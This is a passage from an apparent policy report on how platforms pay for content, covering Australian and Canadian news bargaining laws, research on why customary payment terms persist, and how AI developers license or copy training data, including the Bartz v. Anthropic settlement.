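Australia used competition policy to address the platforms' bargaining power over publishers. Rod Sims, then chair of its competition regulator, said in WARC's *Australia’s News Media Bargaining code hints at global model* that Google and Facebook had been dealing with publishers on a "take it or leave it basis". Parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021. Any platform the government designated under the code had to negotiate with news businesses. If talks failed, each side submitted a final offer and arbitrators chose one, so a side that asked for too much was likely to lose.

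Google threatened to leave Australia, and Microsoft publicly offered Bing as a replacement. Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week. According to State of Digital Publishing, Google and Facebook backed down after the government agreed not to designate a platform that had made enough deals with publishers.

Google soon reached a deal with Seven West Media said to be worth well over A$30 million a year (Press Gazette), and was reportedly finalising one with Nine Entertainment for about $23 million a year over five years (Fortune (2021)). The government never designated a platform under the code, but by late 2022 the platforms had signed more than 30 agreements. A review by the Australian Treasury (2022) concluded that these were highly unlikely to have happened without the code, although the reviewers could not see the agreements because of confidentiality clauses.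 Estimates of their total value range from A$200 million to A$250 million a year.

The code's weakness was that a platform could escape it by dropping news. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. Google kept renewing, but Henderson (2026), an opposition senator, complained in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate* that the government had let those deals "wilt on the vine".

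Parliament closed the gap on 20 August 2026 with the News Bargaining Incentive, which applies from the 2025–26 financial year. JWS's *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026) sets out the terms. Large search and social media companies with more than A$250 million in Australian digital advertising revenue pay 2.75 per cent of that revenue, whether or not they carry news. They can reduce the charge by signing deals with at least eight separate news groups. Each dollar spent cancels A$1.50 of the charge if it goes to a large group and A$2 if it goes to a small or medium-sized one. Deals with any one group can cancel no more than a quarter of the charge. The government distributes the money it collects to news businesses, mostly according to how many journalists they employ.

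A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would pay A$27.5 million if it signed no deals. It would owe nothing more if it spent A$18.3 million on deals with large groups, or A$13.75 million on deals with only smaller ones. Negotiating would therefore save the platform at least A$9 million, but news businesses as a whole would receive more if it refused, because the full A$27.5 million would go to them.

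Maguire (2026) reports that the levy should raise about A$300 million a year from Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. If those companies offset all of it through deals with large groups, publishers would receive about A$200 million, at the low end of the estimates for 2021. In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with James O’Loghlin, Afternoons, ABC Radio* (2026), Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino said the government had designed the scheme to restore deals of roughly the original size. The law excludes search services that rely mainly on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots.

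### Canada

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 followed the Australian model but required platforms to pay for making news available, including by linking to it. In response, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users that summer. Google threatened to block news in search too, then negotiated an exemption in return for paying C$100 million a year. The government had estimated that its formula would cost Google C$172 million and Meta C$62 million.

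Google's payments run until 2029 and are distributed by the Canadian Journalism Collective, an independent body. Meta still blocks news. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), Canada's communications regulator had by late November spent 290 days considering a legal challenge to the way Meta applies the block.

The act may not last in its present form. *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from the large union Unifor, protests at reports that the government nearly exempted Meta before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. MediaPolicy.ca reports that, under the rumoured terms, Meta would restore news without paying for links and would seek licences to use some publishers' work in its AI products. The culture minister has called any talks confidential. Public funding has meanwhile grown. The law professor Michael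 Geist, a long-standing critic of the act, counts about C$1.5 billion for culture and news in the 2026 federal budget and argues that taxpayers are replacing platforms as the source of funding (*From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, 2026).

### The platforms' reply

Google and Meta argue that the readers they send to publishers already compensate them. Google said that it had linked to Canadian news sites 3.6 billion times in 2022, and valued those visits at C$250 million. Evidence from Spain and Canada supports the basic point. Spanish publishers lost visits when Google News closed there. After Meta blocked news in Canada, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, reported in 2024 that the country's news outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and had not made up the loss on other platforms.

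Google has also tried to measure what news is worth to it. From late 2024, it removed European news publishers' pages from the search results of 1 per cent of its users in eight EU countries for about two and a half months. It reported that use of its search engine fell by 0.8 per cent and that search advertising revenue did not change. The revenue result is plausible, as advertisers pay far more for searches like "running shoes" than for searches about elections. But Google designed the test and wanted a low figure, and a short test cannot show whether people would slowly lose trust in a search engine without news.

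Even if these figures are right, they do not show that the fair price is zero. Both sides gain from a link, and the studies mostly measure what each would lose without it. A side that would lose little can insist on favourable terms, so the figures are better evidence of bargaining power than of fairness. The Spanish estimates also concern a news service that existed to send people to articles, so they apply less well to answers that save the reader a visit.

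### Why some laws produced money

The laws that produced money made refusing to pay expensive for the platform. Where it could avoid payment by showing less, it usually did.

| Law | Cheapest way for the platform to avoid paying | Money for publishers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2013 | Stop showing extracts | None from Google | Unenforceable since 2019 |
| Spain, 2014 | Close Google News | None from Google | Compulsory payment replaced in 2021 |
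| EU right, in France | None, after the 2020 order | A reported $76m over three years in the first group deal | In force, with disputes |
| Australia, 2021 | Drop news, and in Google's case possibly search | A$200–250m a year at first | Meta gone, levy added |
| Canada, 2023 | Drop news | C$100m a year from Google, none from Meta | In force, but under pressure |
| Australia, 2026 | Leave the market | About A$300m a year expected | In force since August |

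The difference between Google and Meta in Canada has the same explanation. Meta could remove news and keep a service built around friends, videos and groups, while a search engine without news would have looked incomplete beside Bing. Google also had more to fear from regulators because it already faced antitrust cases over search and advertising.

Making the Australian charge impossible to avoid by dropping news has a drawback, however. CCIA's *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, objects that the charge has no meaningful connection to whether a platform benefits from news. It calls for the United States to prepare trade measures in response. The objection has some merit, because a company that carries no news pays the same rate as one that depends on it. The charge works better as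 a tax that supports journalism than as a price for publishers' pages.

None of these laws changed the original exchange for most of the web. Google still crawls any site that does not block it in robots.txt, and it neither charges nor pays the site for listing its pages. By the four conditions, that zero price is entrenched. It began when a search result was little more than a link, and it has survived the spread of answers on the results page and more than a decade of legislation. News publishers have won money mainly through confidential deals and a levy, and other sites, such as recipe sites and online encyclopedias, have no claim to any of it.

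## What slowed reform in the four cases

Apple could have cut its app store commission at any time since 2008 without anyone's agreement, whereas Spotify needed the major record labels to agree before it could change how it divides royalties. Google and Apple renegotiated their search contract several times but kept its central bargain, while most publishers never had a contract with Google. Seven obstacles account for most of the delay, and no case had all of them.

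### Rates that others copy

When nobody knows what a new service is worth, the rate others already charge is the easiest to defend. The app stores are the clearest example. Apple copied its 30 per cent rate from existing shops, and Google and Samsung then charged the same. Developers could hardly call the rate unusual, and no store had to justify it by its own costs.

Farm leases in Illinois provide independent evidence that a customary share can survive even among well-informed people. Under a crop-share contract, a tenant farms someone else's land for a fixed share of the harvest. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) analysed 935 of these contracts from a 1995 survey. Landowners with better soil could offer a smaller share and still attract tenants, because the same work produces a bigger crop. Yet over 90 per cent of tenants received either half or two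 thirds. In the north of the state, 95 per cent received exactly half, although the best farms in a county often produced nearly twice as much per acre as the worst.

Other parts of the contracts did not make up the difference. In most contracts, the landowner and tenant split the cost of seed and fertiliser equally or the tenant paid all of it. A companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (Burke and Young, 2000), found that tenants on better land earned much more, so under customary terms they received money that landowners could have kept.

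Young and Burke's model shows why a landowner might accept this. Suppose an acre of good land brings in $85 and a tenant will work it for $32. The landowner could offer the tenant 40 per cent, or $34, and keep $51. If the local custom is 50 per cent, following it leaves the landowner $42.50. But the landowner also values matching the neighbours, perhaps because a customary share avoids haggling. If matching each of eight neighbours is worth $3, matching them all is worth $24, which exceeds the $8.50 lost by following custom. The landowner will switch to 40 per cent only after three of the eight have done so.

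A rate of this kind can stay the same for decades and then change quickly. Young and Burke quote the economist Alfred Marshall, who compared custom to raindrops on a window frame, where "the repose is complete till the window is violently shaken". App store rates have changed in a somewhat similar way. Google quickly matched Apple's 2020 cut for small developers.

The comparison with farming is limited, because thousands of landowners take the local share as given while Apple can set its own rate. Custom explains why the stores started at 30 per cent better than it explains why Apple has spent six years in court defending its commission. Custom was not an obstacle to reform in default search, because Google and Apple negotiated their 36 per cent share in secret and other companies had no figure to copy.

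Copying still affects the fees on linked purchases. When the district court made Apple propose a fee this August, a calculation based on direct costs gave a fee of zero (Tsai 2026, *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee*). Apple asked for 15 per cent, pointing out that Google charges 20 per cent on links and that Epic had accepted Google's rates (Sizov 2026, *Apple хоче стягувати 15% з покупок, що здійснені поза App Store*).

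### Contract wording that lawyers reuse

Lawyers usually start a new contract from an old one. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) explains why a clause can remain in use when another would suit the parties better. Courts have already interpreted a common clause, and investors know what it is worth. A company that adopts it also benefits from later rulings on other companies' contracts, as long as those companies keep using the clause.

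Lawyers may also choose a standard clause to protect themselves, even when special wording would, on average, be better for the client. Clients rarely notice when special wording works, but they may fire the lawyer when it fails. If a standard clause fails, the lawyer can point out that everyone else used it.

A preference for the existing arrangement may also have slowed reform. Kahan and Klausner describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and the other with less reliable service at rates 30 per cent lower. When the survey offered them six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent of each group chose what they already had, and only about 6 per cent chose what the other group had. They warn that such studies cannot prove the bias exists, and they only conjecture that it extends to contracts.

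The evidence from actual contracts is stronger. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, studied clauses in 1980s company bonds that protected lenders against events such as takeovers. They found moderate to strong evidence that shared use and switching costs shaped the wording. Nyarko (2019), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, examined half a million agreements that companies reported to the American securities regulator. Most did not specify which court would hear a dispute, which Nyarko attributes to how outside lawyers draft contracts.

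Music streaming fits this research best. Spotify's licences with the major labels usually lasted two years, so both sides had regular chances to choose another formula. They kept the share-of-streams formula, which their accounting systems and auditors already handled. The evidence is indirect because only a few of these licences have become public.

Google's agreement with Apple was not held in place by cautious lawyers copying old terms, because the companies rewrote important parts of it in 2005, 2016 and 2021. App developers sign standard terms, but Apple writes them and can change them when it likes, so lawyers' caution explains little of the delay there. Publishers had no contract to copy, but the robots.txt convention had a similar effect. A publisher who did nothing accepted Google's terms in practice, much as a company that leaves a matter out of its contract accepts the law's default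 rule.

### Reforms that need several parties' consent

If a reform needs several parties' consent, any one of them can block it. No large streaming service could risk losing any of the three major labels. SoundCloud was able to switch to a user-centric payout only because it started with artists it paid directly.

Consent is especially hard to get when a reform moves money between parties who can predict whether they will gain or lose. After the French study of Deezer's data, rap labels could expect to lose from a user-centric payout and classical labels could expect to gain. Because the total pool stays the same, the winners could fully compensate the losers only by handing back everything they had gained. Replacing Britain's small coal wagons with larger ones, by contrast, would have cut operating costs and so created savings that the parties could share.

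Apple can cut its App Store commission without anyone's permission, and a cut would leave no developer with a smaller share of its sales. Even so, reform there took about as long as in default search. So the need for consent can entrench a term, but terms can also become entrenched when no consent is needed.

Judge Mehta refused to ban Google's payments for default search placement partly because a ban would have hurt Mozilla and others that had come to depend on the money. Publishers were divided, and in Spain the large newspapers campaigned for a law whose costs fell mostly on small ones.

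### A weaker side with no alternative

Publishers are the clearest example of a side that could not hold out against a platform's terms. Axel Springer gave in after about two weeks, and Google lost little in that time because it could send people to other newspapers. App developers are in a similar position on the iPhone, although they can sell subscriptions on the web. Most recording artists depend on a label to put their music on Spotify, but the major labels have a lot of bargaining power.

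Apple was never the weaker side in its search agreement with Google, since it had an offer from Microsoft and the means to build its own search engine. The payments lasted because both companies made a lot of money from them. Much of the harm fell on rival search engines and advertisers, who were not parties to the contract and could change it only through the courts or government.

### Secret terms

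Secret terms are harder to challenge because outsiders cannot tell whether they have become unreasonable. The clearest case is default search, where Apple and Google began sharing revenue in 2005 but the public did not learn the percentage until 2023, three years after the Justice Department sued Google. Spotify's 2017 contract restricted what it could tell Sony's artists about payments. Australian officials had to judge their bargaining code without seeing the deals it had produced.

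Secrecy probably matters less than the other obstacles, though. Apple published its 30 per cent rate from the start, but the rate has lasted. Microsoft offered Apple nearly everything Bing would earn, and it did not need to know Google's percentage to do so.

### Obeying a ruling and restoring the charge

A company that loses a case can sometimes comply with the wording of the ruling and recover the money another way. The 2021 injunction against Apple was one page long and did not mention commissions, which left Apple room to charge 27 per cent on linked purchases.

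According to the rulings reproduced in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), Apple appears to have settled on the commission rate in July 2023. It presented a consultants' report dated January 2024 as the basis for the rate, and the judge called its reliance on that report "a sham". Four months after the programme began, Apple had no evidence that any large developer would use the links. The injunction had little practical effect until April 2025, when the judge banned the commission.

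Apple made a comparable change in Europe when the European Union's Digital Markets Act forced it to admit rival app stores to iPhones in 2024. It lowered its commission for developers who accepted new terms, but those terms added a fee of 50 euro cents for each yearly installation beyond the first million, including installations from other stores. *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported in August that the dispute over app sales appeared to be over.

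Google's first choice screen for Android phones had a similar flaw, because rivals had to bid for a place on it. In music streaming, no court or legislature has ordered services to abandon the common pool.

### How long reform took

In the table, "strong", "partial" and "absent" are judgements based on the evidence above, and bold type marks the clearest case of each obstacle. A serious challenge means a lawsuit, a law or a formal government inquiry. A material change is one that altered the term for large companies as well as small ones.

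| | App store commission | Streaming payout | Default search payments | Free use of publishers' pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate copied from others | **Strong** | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Reused contract wording | Partial | **Strong** | Absent | Partial |
| Several parties must consent | Absent | **Strong** | Partial | Absent |
| Reform divides those it affects | Absent | **Strong** | Partial | Partial |
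| Weaker side has no alternative | Strong | Partial | Absent | **Strong** |
| Secret terms | Absent | Strong | **Strong** | Partial |
| Charge restored after a ruling | **Strong** | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| First serious challenge | Epic's lawsuit, August 2020 | British parliamentary report, July 2021 | US lawsuit, October 2020 | German law, August 2013 |
| First material change | US web links free of commission, April 2025 | None to the common pool | One-year limit on US contracts, February 2026 | Payments in France and Australia, early 2021 |
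| Years between | 4.7 | 5.4 so far | 5.3 | 7.5 |

These times depend heavily on what counts as a challenge or a change. Counting from Microsoft's offer to Apple in about 2016, default search took nearly ten years to change. Apple's 2016 discount on older subscriptions, if counted as a material change, came four years before Epic's lawsuit. Deezer changed how it weights streams about two years after the British report, though it kept the common pool. The table therefore can't be used to rank the cases by how entrenched they are. In the table, change took at least four and a half years in every case, even where few of the obstacles were present.

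### What produced change

Binding orders moved the most money, but often only after a second measure blocked the method the company had used to avoid the first. In the United States, a 2025 contempt order did this for a 2021 injunction. In France, a 2020 order did it for the 2019 right to payment, and in Australia, a 2026 levy did it for the 2021 bargaining code.

The gap lasted under a year in France, more than three and a half years in the American case and five and a half in Australia. The French authority moved fast because it ordered talks before finishing its investigation. Such an early order may be wrong, but it stops a company from profiting from delay.

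Appeals courts can also narrow or overturn orders. The Ninth Circuit has already ruled that the permanent ban on Apple's commission went too far, and Google's appeal could end the limits on its search contracts.

Terms changed faster where there was a credible rival. Steam lowered its rate for the best-selling games shortly before Epic opened a store that charged 12 per cent. Apple rejected Microsoft's offer because it expected to earn less from Bing. A rival seems to force a change only if it can reach the same customers and leave those who switch to it no worse off. Microsoft had more effect in Australia, where it offered Bing as a replacement when Google threatened to leave. That probably made it easier for the government to hold its position.

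Companies also made concessions to small players, which cost them relatively little. Apple lowered its commission for small developers but still charged large game companies 30 per cent, and the British labels' promises to songwriters and older artists did not change the royalty pool. These concessions benefited the people who received them, but they also gave small developers and musicians less reason to keep campaigning, which may have helped the main terms survive.

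### Did the terms last because they worked?

The simplest rival explanation is that the terms survived because they suited most of the parties. Kahan and Klausner attribute this view to mainstream economic analysis of company law and accept that most standard terms work reasonably well. But they argue that it does not explain everything, because they found some clauses that did not work well and others that were uniform even though different companies should have wanted different ones.

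One test of this explanation is what people do when somebody removes an obstacle. It does fairly well in streaming. Deezer wanted a user-centric payout but ended up modifying the common pool, and the French figures suggest that most small artists would have gained very little from a user-centric system. The explanation also has support in search. In the American experiment, nearly all the Google users chose Google again when researchers made them pick a search engine.

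This explanation fits the app stores less well. The fitness app Down Dog could tell Android customers that subscriptions cost less on the web, but Apple stopped it from telling iPhone customers. Down Dog sold a much larger share of its subscriptions on the web to Android customers than to iPhone customers. Many iPhone customers apparently paid through Apple because they did not know about the alternative. The explanation also fits the publishers' case less well now that Google often answers users' questions itself.

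The survival of a payment term would not show that it is a good one, even if nothing stood in the way of change. Landowners and tenants in Illinois could agree on any share of the crop, and most chose the customary one. This benefited tenants on good land at the landowners' expense. But uniform shares may have advantages that the survey did not measure. For example, tenants who pay half the cost of fertiliser and keep half the crop have a good reason to use the right amount.

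### What four cases cannot establish

The four cases are included because their terms lasted, so they cannot show how often early payment terms become entrenched. Many such terms disappear. When Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003, it sold every song for 99 cents. It defended that price for years, then gave up the single price in 2009 under pressure from the record labels. Google dropped its rule that publishers with paywalls must let people arriving from Google read some articles free. These terms were as arbitrary as a 30 per cent commission, but because they are gone, hardly anyone studies them.

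Leaving out the terms that vanished also makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose companies set 100 early terms, 50 secret and 50 public, and ten of each kind last 20 years. Secrecy makes no difference in this example, but someone who looked only at the 20 survivors would find that half were secret and might conclude that secrecy had protected them. To find out whether a copied rate or a need for consent delays reform, one would have to know how common each was among the terms that vanished.

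The four cases are not fully independent either. Google appears in three of them and Apple in two, and Google's payments for default search were among Apple's largest sources of services income. Some patterns that look common to platforms may just be the habits of two unusually rich companies that can afford long lawsuits. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of seven obstacles, especially when streaming combines several of them.

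Young and Burke avoided much of this problem because the Illinois survey covered crop-share contracts whether or not their terms were old or controversial. A similar study of platforms would follow a large group of payment terms from the day companies set them. This would be hard because so many of the contracts are secret.

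## How AI developers obtain and pay for training data

AI developers got most of their early data much as search engines had, by copying web pages without asking. They used it for **training**, the process of setting a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) by processing large amounts of data. About 60 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Another 16 per cent came from two collections of books whose origin OpenAI did not disclose. The owners of this material generally received nothing and could object only after they found out.

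*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) argues that publishers tolerated search engines' crawlers because search engines sent them visitors, and that AI developers offer no such exchange.

### How owners opt out

An **opt-out** is a rule that lets others use material unless its owner objects. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, and said that it would obey robots.txt, the file in which website owners already gave instructions to search engines. Google added a setting called Google-Extended a month later. A publisher that wants to appear in search results but not in training data might write:

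```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

The site uses the first two lines to ask OpenAI not to collect its pages for training. Google-Extended is a setting rather than a crawler. Googlebot still copies every page for search, but the site can use Google-Extended to tell Google not to use those copies to train its Gemini models or to support answers in the Gemini app. OpenAI runs a separate crawler for search in ChatGPT, so a publisher can refuse training and still appear there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also lets sites block its training crawler, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026).

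An opt-out does not affect text that a developer already holds. OpenAI released GPT-4 five months before it published GPTBot's name, so no publisher could have used that name to keep its text out of GPT-4. Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary in most countries. Even when developers comply, a newspaper can block GPTBot only from its own site, not from a forum where somebody has pasted its articles.

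In the European Union, an opt-out has more legal weight. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) unless the owner has reserved that right. Reservations for online material must be machine-readable. Research institutions may copy even if the owner objects. Sadeddine and colleagues note that developers have successfully relied on this exception to defend scraping for AI training. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations and publish information about their training data.

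Courts are still working out what "machine-readable" means. In a German case, a photographer sued LAION, an organisation that compiles image datasets, over a picture on an agency's website whose terms, written in ordinary English, banned automated copying. The Hamburg regional court suggested in 2024 that such wording might count as machine-readable because software can now interpret it. The appeal court took a narrower view in December 2025 because LAION had copied the picture in 2021.

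### How Google tied AI answers to search

Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results since 2024. It treated them as part of search, so Google-Extended did not affect them. To stay out, a publisher could block Googlebot and disappear from Google altogether, or add a tag that also removed the ordinary extract beneath its link, but it would lose readers either way.

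At the 2025 hearings on remedies for Google's search monopoly, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified that Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose owners had opted out through Google-Extended.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, acted first. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allowed it to set rules for the company. It consulted on a rule for publishers in January 2026, and the final version, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), is dated 3 June. Google must let publishers keep their pages out of its AI features without lowering their search ranking or changing how it displays their ordinary results. The rule covers both training and **retrieval**, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question so the model can base its answer on them. Google has nine months to extend the control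 from whole sites to single pages.

The rule still has gaps. It does not require Google to remove pages that its models have already learned from, which Google told the CMA would not be feasible. Google may also use opted-out pages that appear in open datasets, on the ground that these are available to everyone, but it may not pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out. Outside search, Google-Extended still covers both training and retrieval, so a publisher cannot let Gemini cite its articles without also letting Google train on them. Google had argued that separate controls would let publishers benefit from AI products without helping to build them.

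Many publishers may be unable to use the opt-out. Some told the CMA that AI Overviews were now so prominent that they could not realistically opt out, much as Axel Springer could not hold out against Google in 2014. The CMA acknowledged this concern and said it would consider payment terms if the opt-out did not lead to a fair exchange of value.

On the day of the British order, Google announced that it would offer the opt-out worldwide. In May it had merged AI Overviews with AI Mode, its more detailed question-answering service. The European Commission, which had opened an antitrust investigation into AI Overviews in December 2025, asked publishers in July whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, doubts that the opt-out gives publishers much power if they lose traffic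 by using it.

The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publisher groups added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Google could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The Commission has already fined Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act over nine of its search services, but that decision does not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

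### Private deals

Some rights holders have negotiated payment through a **bilateral deal**, a private licence with one AI developer. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who keeps a list of such deals, had counted 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The best-known is between OpenAI and News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal. Most of the figures below come from press reports, because the companies rarely publish their terms.

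| Rights holder and developer | Reported value | What the developer can use |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | $250m over five years | Current and archived articles |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60m a year | Users' posts, including for training |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20m–25m a year | Articles and recipes, including for training |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50m a year | Articles, in Meta's AI products |
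| Reach and Amazon, 2026 | Depends on use | Articles, in Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant |

OpenAI's payments to News Corp average $50 million a year, or about half a per cent of the roughly $10 billion in revenue News Corp reported for its 2024 financial year. Kelly argues that comparing the payment with revenue is misleading because licensing existing articles costs almost nothing, so nearly all the money is profit. The payment may exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn.

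The deals often cover more than copying. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that they commonly let a developer draw on articles when it answers questions, and let the publisher use the developer's technology to build its own products. Some also promise traffic or joint projects, and News Corp took part of its payment in credits for OpenAI's services. These extras make it hard to work out what a developer paid for any one right, even when the total is known.

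Training has become less prominent in the deals. Kelly says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training rights, but that only about 40 to 50 per cent now emphasise training. The drop in deals that include training is probably smaller than this, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. Kelly sees the money moving towards the use of content in answers, though he rejects the idea that developers have run out of training material.

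One likely reason is that developers get most of the training value of a news publisher's archive the first time they use it, and they had often copied it already. They need new reporting every day, however. American court rulings in 2025 also made training rights less valuable by suggesting that a developer might not need permission to train on a work it had obtained lawfully.

Developers still have a reason to pay for rights they may not need. Bill Rosenblatt, a copyright specialist writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, compares them to the oil company Texaco, whose staff photocopied articles from scientific journals. Publishers had set up the Copyright Clearance Center to sell photocopying licences, but Texaco refused to buy one and claimed that the copying was fair use. The publishers sued in 1985 and won on appeal ten years later, partly because Texaco could easily have bought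 a licence. An AI developer that buys a licence from News Corp removes one possible plaintiff, but each such deal also helps other owners argue that a licensing market exists.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

**Fair use** is the American rule that permits some copying without consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use in June 2025, and he considered separately the different things Anthropic had done:

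| What Anthropic did | Alsup's ruling |
|---|---|
| Trained Claude on books | Fair use, because the purpose was to generate new text |
| Bought printed books, scanned them and destroyed the paper copies | Fair use, because each scan replaced a copy it owned |
| Downloaded millions of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library | Not fair use |

The piracy ruling exposed Anthropic to large damages. American law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, with the top of the range reserved for deliberate infringement. Alsup certified a class, so the three authors could sue on behalf of other owners of the pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before a trial on damages. The settlement covered 482,460 works, for which the maximum damages would have been about $72 billion.

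The payment comes to about $3,100 a book. AP (2026) reports that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and that owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books. She awarded the authors' lawyers $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they had requested, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Martínez-Olguín approves historic Bartz v. Anthropic Class Action settlement* (2026). That leaves about $2,900 for each listed book before other costs. Authors of trade books normally split this equally with their publishers, so an author would receive around $1,450.

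According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, of about 70 per cent, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed against the approval of the settlement.

The settlement left out many of the books Anthropic had downloaded because it covered only those with a standard book number and a timely American copyright registration, which many foreign and self-published authors do not have. The judge declined to consider objections from people outside the class, although Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) describes these as the most substantial objections.

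Anthropic's payment of $3,100 a book was for past piracy, not for a licence. According to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, the settlement releases the company only from claims over acts before 25 August 2025 and does not cover future training or anything Claude writes. Other authors can still quote the figure as a price for AI training, much as app stores could all point to 30 per cent, and a few private licences are of similar size. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors half of a $5,000 fee for letting an AI developer train on a book for three years. But under Alsup's ruling, a developer can lawfully train on a book after buying one copy, perhaps for $20.

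The settlement therefore sets a rough price for using pirate sites. It may also have changed developers' incentives by making pirated books more expensive than bought ones. Some authors interviewed in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) called the settlement small compensation for the continuing threat from AI.

### Other cases and proposals

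Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case against Meta, which had also downloaded books from pirate sites to train its Llama models. Chhabria held that this was fair use, but stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence. He thought a model that flooded the market with competing books could harm authors enough to defeat a fair use defence, and he expected developers to lose many such cases. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors.

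Both judges refused to count authors' lost licence fees as harm to the market. They thought doing so would be circular, because a fee is due only if the use requires permission. The US Copyright Office disagreed in a May 2025 report, saying that an available or likely licensing market counts against fair use. The Texaco argument has not yet succeeded against AI training, but other courts may accept it.

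In an earlier case, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright by using its legal summaries to train a research tool. The tool was not a chatbot, and it competed directly with the material used to train it. Ross appealed. None of the three trial rulings binds other courts, and because Anthropic settled, an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's reasoning.

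Publishers are still suing AI companies. Tobitt counted around a dozen claims against OpenAI by June 2026, including one the New York Times filed in December 2023, and about six against the AI search company Perplexity. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its case by signing a commercial agreement with OpenAI. Kelly expects the Times to settle as well, before OpenAI goes public. If the strongest plaintiffs keep settling, the law may stay unclear for everyone else.

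Governments outside the United States are considering different starting points:

- **Britain** allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government said it preferred an exception for AI training with an opt-out, but backed away after protests from musicians and authors. In June 2026 the CMA described the government's work on the subject as still under way. British law may have limited reach in any case. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim over training from a case against Stability AI because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.
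- **The EU** has kept the opt-out while politicians debate whether it is enough. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in 2025 for payment to owners and for a presumption that a developer used their work if it fails to disclose its sources. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the data-mining exception did not protect OpenAI when its models had memorised song lyrics.
- **India** may go furthest. A government committee proposed in December 2025 that developers should be free to train on any lawfully accessed work, that owners should have no right to refuse, and that developers should pay a set share of their revenue.

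### Why a powerful buyer underpays for original work

Winning the right to refuse the use of their work for training would not guarantee creators a good price. In the model in *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026), one large AI firm underpays creators even though they have strong copyright and negotiating costs nothing.

In the model, the firm offers each creator a price per unit of effort. The creator decides how much effort to make, and each extra unit is harder than the last. The firm earns more when its AI gives more accurate answers, and it treats each creator's work as an imperfect estimate of the right answer. Some of the error is the creator's own, and effort reduces it. The rest comes from a fashion or prejudice that creators share to different degrees, so collecting more work of the same kind does not remove it. Original creators have little of this shared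 error.

Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort is worth $1 to the firm, and doing *h* units costs the creator *h*²/200 dollars. The next unit costs the creator *h*/100 dollars, so a creator offered 50 cents a unit does 50 units.

| Price per unit | Units produced | Firm's profit | Creator's gain after costs | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 25 | $18.75 | $3.13 | $21.88 |
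| **$0.50** | **50** | **$25.00** | **$12.50** | **$37.50** |
| $0.75 | 75 | $18.75 | $28.13 | $46.88 |
| $1.00 | 100 | $0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

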